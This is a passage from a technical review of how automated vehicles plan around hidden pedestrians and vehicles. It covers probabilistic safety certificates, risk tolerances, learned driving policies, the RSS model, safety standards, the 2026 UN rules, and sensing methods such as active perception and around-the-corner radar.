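Every type of limit worked at some setting, but the right setting depended on the scene. Limiting braking to 20% of the maximum prevented the collision on the road with parked vehicles but not the one in the left turn. In the turn, the car probably slowed too late and then had to brake harder than under the 10% limit. Moller and colleagues say that none of their thresholds suits all traffic situations. On the road with parked vehicles, the harm limit that prevented the collision slowed the car to 0.7 m/s (2.7 km/h), not much faster than the lowest speed limit of 0.46 m/s that Graubohm and colleagues calculated under their main assumptions.

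This probably happens because the score leaves out the probability that anyone is there. In the module, $p$ is the probability of hitting a phantom agent the software has already placed on the road, so an empty street at 4 a.m. gets the same score as a busy one at noon. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) likewise assumes that each connected stretch of hidden lane contains one relevant vehicle. Such planners account for how severe a collision would be but keep some of the worst-case planner's caution about whether one will occur.

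A later version by Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz (2025), in *From Shadows to Safety*, adds phantom agents with different behaviours and a memory of which areas were recently empty. They report a better balance between safety and traffic flow in simulation but say the method still needs real-world testing. Computing time may also be an obstacle. In the 2024 module, predicting the movements of phantom vehicles typically took 110 milliseconds per time step on a laptop, longer than the whole planning cycle of the worst-case planner by Orzechowski and colleagues.

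### Keeping the probability of safety above a limit

Wang and colleagues set a limit on the probability of a collision and derive the braking needed to stay within it. Let $S$ be the event that the car keeps at least a minimum distance from every pedestrian, seen or hidden, at every time step from now until a horizon $T$. They require

$$P(S) > 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated probability of failure. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the car must have at least a 90% chance of staying safe.

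The car cannot know the true state of the road, so it works with $\Psi$, the probability of staying safe given what it can currently observe. At each time step its acceleration must satisfy

$$A\Psi \ge -\alpha\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $A\Psi$ is the expected rate of change of $\Psi$, and $\alpha$ multiplies the bracket by a constant, which was 0.2 in the main tests. $\Psi$ must fall more slowly as it nears its lower limit, $1 - \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $\Psi$ is 0.95, $\Psi$ may fall by no more than 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 per second. At 0.90 it may not fall at all, and at 0.85 it must rise by at least 0.01 per second.

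To find the acceleration $u$, Wang and colleagues split the change in $\Psi$ into the part due to the car's speed $v$ and the part due to its position $p$:

$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial v}\, u + \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial p}\, v \ge -\alpha\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s and $\Psi$ has dropped to 0.88. Each extra metre per second would lower $\Psi$ by 0.05, and each metre closer to the crossing lowers it by 0.01. The condition becomes −0.05$u$ − 0.08 ≥ 0.004, so the car must brake at 1.68 m/s² or more. The controller chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the one its ordinary cruise control would have chosen. This calculation is quicker than searching a belief tree.

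Wang and colleagues prove that if the car starts with a high enough probability of safety and satisfies the condition at every step, the probability never falls below $1-\epsilon$. The theorem assumes that some possible acceleration satisfies the condition. If none does, they suggest relaxing $\epsilon$ or $\alpha$, which would loosen the tolerance in the hardest situations. Their published algorithm also keeps using the cruise control until $\Psi$ has fallen to the limit, whereas the theorem requires the condition to hold at all times. With time steps of 0.05 seconds, the overshoot should be small, but the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

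Wang and colleagues estimate $\Psi$ with a Monte Carlo method, running many random simulations. In each run, the car starts at a given position and speed, and pedestrians emerge at random times. The car cruises until it sees one, then brakes. The estimate is the share of runs with no collision within 10 seconds. They computed these estimates in advance for a grid of positions 2 m apart and speeds 0.5 m/s apart, so the car only has to look them up while driving.

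This works for the tolerances they tested, 0.05 and 0.1. With 1,000 runs and a true probability of 95%, the estimate is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. For a tolerance of one in a million, 1,000 runs would nearly always contain no collisions, and the table would show 100% almost everywhere. In a cell where the collision probability equals that tolerance, it takes about 10 million runs to get ten collisions. A table covering 180 m and speeds up to 15 m/s has about 2,700 cells and would need about 27 billion runs, unless the simulation concentrated on the dangerous cases.

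### What the simulator showed

The tests took place in CARLA, the driving simulator that Zhang and Fisac also used. A parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed the car's path at 1 m/s. Wang and colleagues compared their controller with five others, using 50 runs for each combination of starting position and speed. Averaged over the five combinations they report, the results were:

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average travel time |
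|---|---|---|
| Certificate of Wang and colleagues | 99.2% | 21.6 s |
| Braking whenever the estimated risk is above zero | 99.2% | 37.7 s |
| Planned stop at the junction | 96.0% | 29.9 s |
| OA-MPC | 89.2% | 33.6 s |
| Cruise control with emergency braking | 80.0% | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving model | 62.6% | 22.6 s |

The certificate matched the safest alternative and took little more than half the time. But that alternative is a crude form of worst-case control that brakes with a fixed force for a quarter of a second whenever it detects any risk. OA-MPC, the planner by Firoozi and colleagues, is closer to the worst-case methods in the literature. Its proof should have ruled out collisions with a moving car, and Wang and colleagues blame the ones that occurred on an inaccurate model of how the simulated car moved. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much faster the certificate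 is than a worst-case planner with an accurate model.

Fifty runs is also a small sample for testing a claim about probability. In one setting with a tolerance of 5%, one of the 50 runs using the certificate had a collision. A true collision rate as high as 9% could plausibly give that result.

### Where the prior comes from

The simulated truck hid a steady stream of pedestrians. The first usually appeared within a few seconds, and the others followed about six seconds apart. The main uncertainty was therefore when someone would emerge, whereas on most real streets it is whether anyone will emerge at all. Wang and colleagues also tested a different arrival pattern and a case with no pedestrians, and the controller drove differently each time. The guarantee applies only if the simulated arrival pattern matches the one on the street.

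A company could use its fleet's recordings to estimate how often people actually step out from behind parked vehicles. But it will have little data on any particular gap. If a car has passed the same spot 1,000 times and nobody has emerged, the true chance could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 times one in a million. The company would have to pool data from many places that its engineers judge to be similar. Recordings also leave out anyone who stayed hidden, so they can be used to estimate how often people emerged under past conditions, but not how many people were behind the vehicles.

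Learning the risk from data does not necessarily solve this. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) trains a model on recorded traffic scenes to which a generator has added possible hidden road users. The number the generator adds partly determines how often such a model predicts a hidden road user.

The estimate should rise sharply near a school and at certain times of day. The next table uses the earlier example, with 5 m of clear distance and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and the same limit of one serious or fatal injury per million passings. The probabilities that somebody steps out are invented.

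| Place and time | Chance that somebody steps out | Highest acceptable risk of serious injury if they do | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a school at closing time | 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% | 23 km/h |
| Ordinary street | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 31 km/h |
| Very quiet street | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | No limit |

Near the school, the car must be able to stop, because even the gentlest impact carries a risk of more than 1% on the injury curve used earlier. That curve leaves out children, so the true limits would be lower. On the very quiet street, the same rule wouldn't slow the car at all. A planner with an outdated map or the wrong term dates in its calendar could use the quiet-street figure outside a school and drive past the children at full speed.

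Uncertainty about the probability that someone is hidden is a reason for caution. If a planner gives equal weight to estimates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 3,900, which is roughly half the higher estimate but 25 times the lower one. A designer who averages correctly will therefore get a cautious car wherever the data are poor, and on many streets this would bring back some of the delays caused by a planner that assumes the worst case.

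Weighing by probability also raises a question of fairness. A child who runs out on a street where children are rare gets less protection than one who runs out near a school, although the impact would hurt both just as badly. A worst-case planner protects both equally. The argument for a probabilistic planner is that it prevents more injuries for the same total delay, because it slows the vehicle most where people are most likely to emerge.

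### Who chooses the tolerance

Wang and colleagues describe $\epsilon$ as a design parameter for balancing caution against the ability to keep moving. Values of 0.05 and 0.1 are useful for a demonstration but far too high for a street, since they allow a collision in one of every 20 or 10 passings, respectively.

One in a million per passing sounds safe, but the number of passings matters:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10 \text{ expected collisions}$$

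If the tolerated risk is one collision per million passings, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 100 parked vans a day can expect a collision every ten days. The fleet makes 10 million passings in 100 days, and if collisions are independent, the chance of having none in that period is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The same risk looks negligible to the owner of one car, which would take 27 years to make one million passings.

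The risk tolerance also needs a clear unit. Wang and colleagues' certificate limits the risk over a time horizon (10 seconds in their simulations), and a long trip contains many such periods. If a car ran a 5% risk of collision in each of 50 independent periods, it would have a 92% chance of at least one collision. To compare two companies, a regulator would need the tolerance per kilometre or per hour. The regulator would also need the assumed frequency of hidden pedestrians, because a company could otherwise meet a strict limit by assuming that they are rare.

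Letting the developer choose $\epsilon$ creates a conflict of interest, because the company and its passengers gain from faster trips while people on foot bear most of the risk. This is a reason for a public body to set the figure, or at least approve it. Every car that moves past an occluder takes some risk, and even worst-case planners accept some when they assume that no pedestrian runs faster than a chosen speed. Some people may object to any official number of acceptable collisions, but stating $\epsilon$ explicitly at least lets outsiders dispute it.

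### Whether learned policies slow down

Many newer systems, such as end-to-end driving policies, have no explicit prior or tolerance. These policies are neural networks that learn to turn sensor data directly into a driving plan, usually by imitating recorded or simulated drivers. Wang and colleagues doubt that such a network can learn the right response to a hidden person, because the person isn't in the input. In their tests, one such network, TransFuser, slowed for trees and street lights and then hit pedestrians at the junction. They used a published version without retraining it for the scene, so the result may reflect unfamiliar surroundings more than occlusion.

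The van itself is visible, though, and a network could learn to slow down for it. Whether it does depends on the expert driver it is trained to imitate. In simulation, that expert often knows the position of every road user, including the hidden ones. It brakes for a van with a child behind it and drives quickly past a van with no one behind it, but the two vans look the same in the camera images. *LEAD* (2025) found that this mismatch can measurably limit driving performance, and that narrowing the gap between what the expert and the network can see improved results.

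In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy, Alberti, without an expert. It learned by trial and error from simple rendered camera views, and copies of it controlled every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Walls and parked cars blocked the view, and any agent that crashed had to stop for the rest of the episode. After about 35 million km of simulated driving, Alberti slowed in scenes with many occluders and where its view ended, then sped up once the road ahead was clear, although nobody had programmed it to do so. This is good evidence that a network can learn caution from the consequences of collisions, but the images were made of flat coloured shapes and the policy has not driven a real car.

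Models trained on real driving data did poorly in tests with hidden pedestrians by Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They reconstructed real streets in 3D, inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian behind it, and made the pedestrian emerge 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision would occur. They then checked whether each model's planned paths would hit the pedestrian. The collision-free rate was 26% for AutoVLA and 39% for ReCogDrive.

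Five rounds of extra training on such scenes raised these rates to 58% and 77%. The training examples came from a rule-based expert that slowed before the occluding vehicle whether or not anyone was behind it, so its slowing did not depend on information the models lacked. Both models learned to slow down before reaching the vehicle, but their braking after the pedestrian appeared improved much less.

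Luo and colleagues also built a copy of each scene without the pedestrian, to check for needless braking. When they trained the model without these copies, the collision-free rate rose to 94%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. When they included the copies, the model braked needlessly in at most 1.3% of the scenes without a pedestrian. A high collision-free rate therefore means little unless the model is also tested on matching scenes where no pedestrian emerges.

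On a full-size vehicle, ReCogDrive passed safely in 1 of 5 runs before the extra training and in 4 of 5 after it. With so few runs, an improvement at least that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time if the training had no effect.

The mix of training scenes acts as an implicit prior on whether a pedestrian is hidden. Luo and colleagues generated one empty scene for every scene with a pedestrian, so pedestrians appeared far more often than they would on any real street. Adding more empty scenes would probably make the model drive faster past parked vans. The developer would then have changed the car's tolerance for risk without choosing a value of $\epsilon$.

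## Which hidden road users a system must allow for

Every planner described so far leaves out some hidden road users. Orzechowski and colleagues assume that no hidden car exceeds 110% of the speed limit, and Wang and colleagues tested their certificate with pedestrians who crossed at 1 m/s. If such limits are too narrow, the car can pass every check and still hit a running child, but it hardly moves if they allow for anything physically possible.

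### Behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable

The usual compromise is to allow for behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable, meaning physically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. The engineering association IEEE applied this idea to automated driving in its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846. For a set of common traffic scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions a developer must make about how other road users could move, such as a maximum speed or acceleration, but the developer chooses the numbers. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose them, check them and update them as a scene unfolds.

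Work on hidden road users has come more slowly. In June 2022, IEEE (2022) listed behaviour under limited visibility among the proposals for further work. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (a 2023 paper) derived limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic but left occluded road users for later. In 2025, IEEE approved an amendment to the standard that adds more scenarios and types of road user. The standard does not cover perception errors, and IEEE's working group warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer can use the standard to state an assumption about a hidden child, but still has to decide how fast the child might run.

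The word "measurable" excludes little, because a fleet that drives far enough will eventually record people doing almost anything they can do on a road. Taken literally, it would require the car to allow for more of these actions every year. The developer therefore needs a cut-off rate, and choosing one raises the same questions as choosing the tolerance $\epsilon$.

The choice of data matters as much as the cut-off. Suppose that 1% of recorded pedestrians are running children, and they are the fastest people in the recordings. A speed cut-off that covers 99% of recorded pedestrians would leave out all of those children. A parked car also hides a small child more easily than an adult, so children probably make up a larger share of hidden pedestrians than of recorded ones.

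### How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treats hidden space

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) addresses the same limits in terms of who would be to blame for a collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye set out the model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The model defines a "proper response" to each kind of danger, such as braking at a minimum rate after a fixed reaction time. Anyone who fails to make the proper response before a collision is responsible for it.

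A car may be in danger from a hidden road user without knowing it, so the model adds rules about what the car must assume:

1. Start by assuming that any hidden position could contain a road user moving at any speed.
2. Rule out speeds that are unreasonable for that place. The model has lower and upper limits for speed along the road and across it, which depend partly on who has priority.
3. Rule out situations that could have arisen only if somebody had already failed to respond properly to a danger.
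4. Drive so that a proper response is possible in every case that remains.
5. Once nothing blocks the line of sight to a road user, respond to them like anybody else in view, even if they were moving unreasonably. The model calls this moment the exposure time.
6. Keep to the speeds that others may reasonably assume, because the car may itself be hidden from them.

A car could never pull out of a blind junction without assuming an upper limit on the speed of hidden cars, because a distant one might always be going fast enough to hit it. Similarly, a limit on speed across the road lets a car pass a parked bus without slowing down much, because it can assume that nothing is moving quickly sideways from behind the bus. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to people on foot by letting the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut into its path.

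That assumption is hard to reconcile with another part of the model, which gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street and requires cars to be cautious around them. It also seems to conflict with a 2018 Mobileye document. According to Graubohm and colleagues, the document sets two conditions for clearing a car of blame when it hits a pedestrian who emerges from an occlusion. The car must stop accelerating as soon as it can see the pedestrian, and its average speed from then until the impact must be lower than the pedestrian's.

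Both averages cover the same period, so the speed condition requires the car to travel less far than the pedestrian. In the earlier example, the car passes 1 m from a parked van. Its bumper is 3 m away when the child comes into view, and the child has 1.5 m to run before reaching the car's path. If the bumper hits the child there, the car has travelled twice as far as the child and is responsible. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that RSS may require a car to pass such places at less than 10 km/h, even before anyone appears.

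The RSS model does not set the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers and regulators to agree on them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) left out the RSS rule on limited visibility because it was too vague to formalise. Under Nvidia's Safety Force Field, a rival model from 2019, a vehicle is meant to assume that relevant road users are present in all occluded areas, but Graubohm and colleagues note that Nvidia did not disclose its assumptions about those road users.

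The main theorem of RSS is that no collisions can occur if everyone follows its rules, even where occluders block the view. Its proof for hidden road users assumes the occluder is another road user who is responding properly to the people on both sides. If the occluder is a wall or an empty parked van, which cannot respond to anyone, the result depends on hidden people keeping to the speeds the model assumes for them, even though a young child doesn't know those speeds.

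### Four hard cases

A child running out from between parked cars is plainly foreseeable, and several of the court cases described earlier involved one. But allowing for a running child can require very low speeds. At a gap of 1 m, it reduced the safe speed calculated earlier to 3 km/h. A developer who leaves out the running child does so to avoid delay, and calling the child's behaviour unforeseeable would hide that choice.

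Ordinary speeding was so common in Waymo's observations that a planner which assumes hidden cars obey the limit will often be wrong. Cars going at twice the limit are rarer. Suppose an automated car needs 4 seconds to cross a road with a 50 km/h limit. To be clear before a hidden car arrives, it must see 56 m along the road if that car obeys the limit, 61 m if it is going 10% faster, and 111 m if it is going at 100 km/h. Allowing for the extra 10% makes little difference at most junctions, but allowing for 100 km/h could stop the automated car from crossing at all where a building stands near the corner. These distances assume that the speeding driver does not brake.

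Allowing for a cyclist riding the wrong way restricts the vehicle much less. The planner by Orzechowski and colleagues ignores lanes whose traffic is driving out of view, so a wrong-way cyclist could come from a side that it never checks. In the 2.25 seconds that its car needs to stop from 9 m/s, a cyclist at 5 m/s covers 11 m, compared with 35 m for the hidden cars the planner already allows for. In RSS, the designer could include the cyclist by setting the lower limit on speed along the lane to −5 m/s instead of zero.

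A person lying in the road does not move, so a car that keeps to its sight-limited speed should be able to stop, provided that its sensors can detect something so low. Stopping is harder when another vehicle hides the person. If a lidar is 2 m above the road and a car 1.5 m tall is driving 10 m ahead, the lidar cannot see a person lying beyond that car, 0.3 m high, at less than 34 m, and the person stays hidden as both cars get closer. If the car in front swerves at the last moment and leaves the person 15 m ahead of a following car travelling at 50 km/h, the following car hits the person at about 23 km/h, even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s².

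RSS covers a similar case, in which the car in front hides a stationary car. The driver behind is allowed to assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that normal motorway driving would otherwise be impossible, because a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of at least 45 m. They admit that if the driver in front swerves and the driver behind hits the stationary car, responsibility can be unclear, because the driver behind made an allowed assumption and the driver in front did not hit anyone.

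These cases suggest that a developer should consider both how often a behaviour occurs and how much allowing for it would hinder the car. Leaving out wrong-way cyclists because they are uncommon makes little sense if allowing for them barely slows the car.

### Hazards without a broken part

Engineers can add a backup in case a lidar stops working, but a lidar that cannot see through a van has not failed. Hazards that arise when no component has failed fall under ISO 21448, published in 2022, rather than the older car-safety standard ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. These hazards may come from the limits of a sensor or algorithm, a gap in the specification, or foreseeable misuse. In the terms of ISO 21448, a parked van that hides a child is a triggering condition, because it can set off unsafe behaviour in a system that is working normally.

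ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A child may run from behind a van, and the car is going too fast to stop | The same van, but the car is going slowly enough to stop |
| **Unknown** | Nobody on the team has considered wrong-way cyclists, and the car would hit one | Nobody has considered them, but the car would stop in time anyway |

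"Unknown" here means overlooked by the developers during design, whereas an unknown cell on the car's map is a place the car cannot currently observe. Developers can therefore have fully anticipated a street scenario in which many cells are unknown.

Developers try to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios. They search for overlooked scenarios through analysis, simulation and road driving, and reduce the risk from the ones they find. For a hidden child, they could lower the car's speed, add sensors at its front corners or remove narrow streets from the operational design domain. They must then compare the remaining risk with criteria for what is acceptable.

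Under the RSS approach, judging a hidden child's behaviour unreasonable may clear the car of responsibility, but the scenario still counts as known and hazardous. Measuring the remaining risk requires data on how often pedestrians emerge. In 2023, Graubohm and colleagues found no general agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

### What the rules require where the view is blocked

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. Manufacturers will have to maintain audited safety processes, monitor their vehicles in service and show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The systems must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

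The requirements the UN announced are general and set no speed for passing occluders. In a March report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, monitoring and the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers will therefore probably have to justify their own assumptions about hidden road users. Officials were still revising the guidance, with examples of how to interpret the rules, for a meeting in September 2026.

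The same requirements went into two international agreements with different legal effects. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives them six months to object to the new regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in October 2026. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Each country must put that version into effect through its own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

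The EU has had its own regulation since August 2022. Graubohm and colleagues quote its requirement for "risk minimising behaviour when critical situations could become imminent", with obstructed pedestrians and cyclists as examples. The regulation does not describe this behaviour further. It also requires a car to avoid a crossing pedestrian only if the time left before the collision is above a minimum, which rises with the car's speed.

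With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 0.9 seconds to avoid a pedestrian, and one at 50 km/h needs 1.3 seconds. If someone steps out 1.1 seconds ahead, only the slower car can stop in time. A threshold that excuses the faster car gives its developer no reason to make it slow down beforehand. The general requirement to minimise risk could fill this gap, but only if approval authorities interpret it as covering the car's speed before anyone appears.

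US federal policy has been vaguer. A 2016 policy document said automated vehicles must "yield to pedestrians" and "provide safe distance", but the passages that Graubohm and colleagues cite do not mention a speed for blind spots. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft UN rules and how they might relate to future domestic action. The US vote in June did not by itself impose those rules on American manufacturers.

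### Whether to presume that people obey the rules

The dispute over presuming compliance is mainly about people the car cannot detect. RSS requires a car to brake for a visible pedestrian who has entered the road without priority, if it has room to brake. The presumption affects how fast the car may approach before it can detect whether anyone is there.

The case for making presumptions about how other road users will behave is partly practical. Without any, a car could not cross at a blind junction or follow another car at a normal distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that very defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic. A shared set of rules lets each road user plan without knowing everyone else's intentions, and usually makes it possible to identify someone who broke them after a collision.

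However, assigning responsibility does not make a street safer for someone who cannot follow the rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the model's safety proof assumes other vehicles act responsibly. Graubohm and colleagues make the related criticism that RSS mainly aims to rule out responsibility, which is different from showing that the risk is reasonable. If a version of RSS presumed that hidden children will stay put, a fleet could follow it and hit as many children as human drivers do without ever being responsible. *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), prepared to support IEEE 2846, also says that relying on people to follow traffic rules is not enough.

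The principle of trust in German law lets drivers expect others to obey the rules, but Graubohm and colleagues note that it covers only adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgment. A driver who cannot see behind a van cannot tell whether an adult or a child is there, so the principle, taken strictly, does not let the driver assume that a hidden person will stay out of the road. Normal driving past parked cars already involves a risk to children that the principle does not justify.

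A developer can apply the presumption to only some road users. It is reasonable to assume that hidden drivers stay within a modest margin above the speed limit, because most of them know the rules and can brake. The argument is much weaker for pedestrians on residential streets. In the earlier calculations, a car with a 0.3-second reaction time could drive at 21 km/h, which is slow but usable, and still allow for a running child if it kept 2 m from the parked cars.

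When the gap is 1 m, many developers will refuse to make their cars drive as slowly as the same allowance requires. They could use wider streets or accept the risk. If they accept it, their safety case should estimate how many children the cars will hit, regardless of who would be legally responsible.

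## Ways of seeing or inferring what is hidden

Most of the delay in the earlier examples comes from unknown space close to the vehicle's path. If the vehicle learns that some of that space is empty, it can go faster at no extra risk. To check the space, it can move to a better viewpoint, detect indirect signs of a hidden person, or receive data from sensors elsewhere.

### Moving to see more

In an earlier example, a car that passed a metre further from a parked van could detect a child sooner. Choosing positions for the view they give is called active perception. Zhang and Fisac's car did this when it dropped back behind a truck to see more of the oncoming lane. In *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions* (2024), a car keeps to the left of its lane to see the entry to a pedestrian crossing sooner. Its planner uses detailed maps to predict views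 beyond its sensors' current range.

In *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles*, Narksri (2022) tested a planner of this kind in the CARLA simulator. The planner generates several paths at different distances from the centre of the lane. For points along each path, it uses a 3D map and live lidar data to estimate what share of the relevant road the car could see. It then adds a penalty for poor visibility to each path's other penalties and chooses the path with the lowest total.

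In one test, the car stopped behind a parked truck that it could pass only by entering the opposite lane. A second truck was parked out of sight in front of the first. A driver who pulled out without knowing about the second truck might find no room to pull back in.

| Distance between the trucks | Second truck found, visibility planner | Second truck found, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 17 of 50 runs | 2 of 50 runs |
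| 15 m | 39 of 50 runs | 6 of 50 runs |
| 20 m | 45 of 50 runs | 5 of 50 runs |

Most of the ordinary planner's few successes happened by chance, when the detector misplaced an obstacle and the car swerved to the side with the better view. But even the visibility planner missed the second truck in most runs when that truck was only 10 m ahead of the first.

The benefit was much smaller at a T-junction, where a car was hidden round the corner. With extra objects blocking the view at the corner, the visibility planner detected the car on average between 0.9 m earlier and 0.2 m later than the ordinary planner, depending on the car's position. At 30 km/h, a vehicle covers 0.9 m in about a tenth of a second. Narksri also warns that driving near the edge of a lane brings the vehicle closer to nearby road users, who may misread the movement and react unsafely.

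A higher sensor helps with low occluders. In the earlier example of a small child completely hidden behind a car, raising the lidar from 2 m to 3 m would bring the whole child into view, because the ray that grazes the car's roof would reach the ground where the child stands. But if the child stood 1 m behind the car, the higher lidar would still miss them. A delivery robot with its sensor 1 m above the ground can't see over the car from any distance.

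### Waiting for imaginary traffic

Sometimes a vehicle can improve its view only by moving into the space it is unsure about. Suppose a car stops where two 5 m wide roads cross, with walls right up to the corners. Its lidar is on the roof, 2 m behind the front bumper. When the bumper reaches the edge of the crossing road, the lidar can see along that road for

$$\frac{(2 + 2.5) \times 2.5}{2} \approx 5.6 \text{ m}$$

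measured from the middle of the junction. A worst-case planner has to assume that another car is just beyond that point. At 30 km/h, this phantom agent would enter the junction in 0.4 seconds. The waiting car, which is 4.5 m long and accelerates at 3 m/s², needs 2.5 seconds to get across. It can't go until it sees further, and it can't see further until it goes. In Narksri's simulation of this junction, a planner that assumed constant-speed phantom cars was still waiting when the run ended after 20 seconds. The same planner crossed a junction of two 15 m wide roads without stopping.

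Narksri breaks this deadlock by considering what approaching drivers can see. The waiting car's bumper is ahead of its lidar, so a driver on the crossing road can see the bumper before the lidar can detect the driver. The planner simulates many possible hidden cars and tracks how long each driver could have seen the waiting car. Once that time reaches 2.3 seconds, it assumes the driver will stop if braking at 1.5 m/s² or less is enough, and will otherwise slow down gently. Within a few seconds, all the simulated cars near the junction are giving way. The automated car then moves forward, sees more of the road and completes the crossing.

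The drivers' behaviour in this model comes partly from recordings of 18 people making 232 crossings at four blind junctions in Nagoya. Most of them slowed down, but some drove through fairly fast. The model's main assumption is that drivers give way because they have seen a waiting car. This is Narksri's interpretation of the recordings, and the analysis did not test it separately. A driver looking at a phone would not behave that way, and the model leaves out cyclists and pedestrians. The planner therefore replaces one assumption about hidden drivers with a more convenient one, without observing that the road is empty.

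Moving the sensor is more dependable. With the lidar at the front bumper, the simulated car slowed to 1.8 m/s (6.6 km/h) and crossed the narrow junction without stopping, because it could see along the crossing road almost as soon as it got there. A car without such a sensor can at least creep forward slowly enough to stop for anyone who appears, while leaving room for others to pass. Narksri recorded an experienced driving instructor doing much the same at two of the junctions, pausing at the stop line and then edging out for a better view.

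### What other drivers' behaviour reveals

Other road users may see space that is hidden from the vehicle. If a driver in the next lane brakes sharply for no visible reason, someone may be crossing in front of that car. *People as Sensors* (2017) used this idea to fill in a map, with data from people in a driving simulator.

Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, extended the method to several drivers at once and tested it on recordings from a real junction without traffic lights. A neural network takes one second of a visible driver's movements and produces several possible maps of the 20 × 30 m area ahead of that driver, each with a probability. The software then combines the maps from all visible drivers to fill in hidden cells on the automated car's own map.

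In one example, a car waiting to turn left blocks the automated car's view of oncoming traffic. While the driver waits, the method marks the hidden space as occupied, and a car is indeed passing through it. When the driver starts to turn, the method marks the space as free.

Other behaviour is ambiguous. A driver moving at a steady speed could be following traffic or have an empty road ahead, and the network gives these possibilities similar probabilities. The method correctly classified 72.2% of the hidden cells for which it made an estimate, and 66.0% of the occupied ones. A version of the 2017 method correctly classified 83.4% of the occupied cells but was less accurate on free cells.

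The overall figure is a poor guide to safety. The published scores imply that only 1% to 2% of these cells were occupied, so a program that labelled every cell free would be right about 98% of the time and miss every hidden car. The 66.0% is more informative, although it is based on square metres of road rather than vehicles. All the results come from one junction and rest on the assumption that the automated car tracks every visible driver correctly.

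A driver who brakes gives much stronger evidence of a hidden pedestrian than a driver who doesn't brake gives of a clear road. Suppose, using invented figures, that a child is about to run out in 1 of every 1,000 passes, and that the driver ahead brakes in 60% of those cases and in 2% of other passes. If the driver brakes, the probability that a child is about to run out rises from 0.1% to 2.9%, and if the driver doesn't, it falls only to 0.04%. The fall would be even smaller if the same van also blocked the other driver's view.

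### Echoes, feet and shadows

Radar waves can bounce off a wall or parked car, reach a person round the corner and return by the same route. The echo seems to come from behind the reflecting surface, as an object in a mirror seems to be behind the glass, so the software must locate the surface and trace the path back to the person. In *Seeing Around Street Corners*, Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues (2019) detected and tracked hidden road users this way in real street scenes, using parked cars and house fronts as reflectors. They chose radar because light scatters from ordinary surfaces and its indirect signal fades with the fourth power of distance, so that doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal.

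*Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (2025) uses radar to locate pedestrians hidden between parked cars. A camera helps to locate the parked cars, radar corrects their distances, and the software then works out which radar echoes bounced off the cars.

However, the returning signals are weak. In *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface*, Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram (2026) strengthened them with an engineered panel that directs the radar beam into the hidden area. In their experiments, the radar detected the distinctive motion of a hidden person walking. A city could put such panels at its worst corners, but elsewhere a car would depend on whatever surfaces were there. A person standing still is also harder to detect, because their echo has no frequency shift to separate it from the background.

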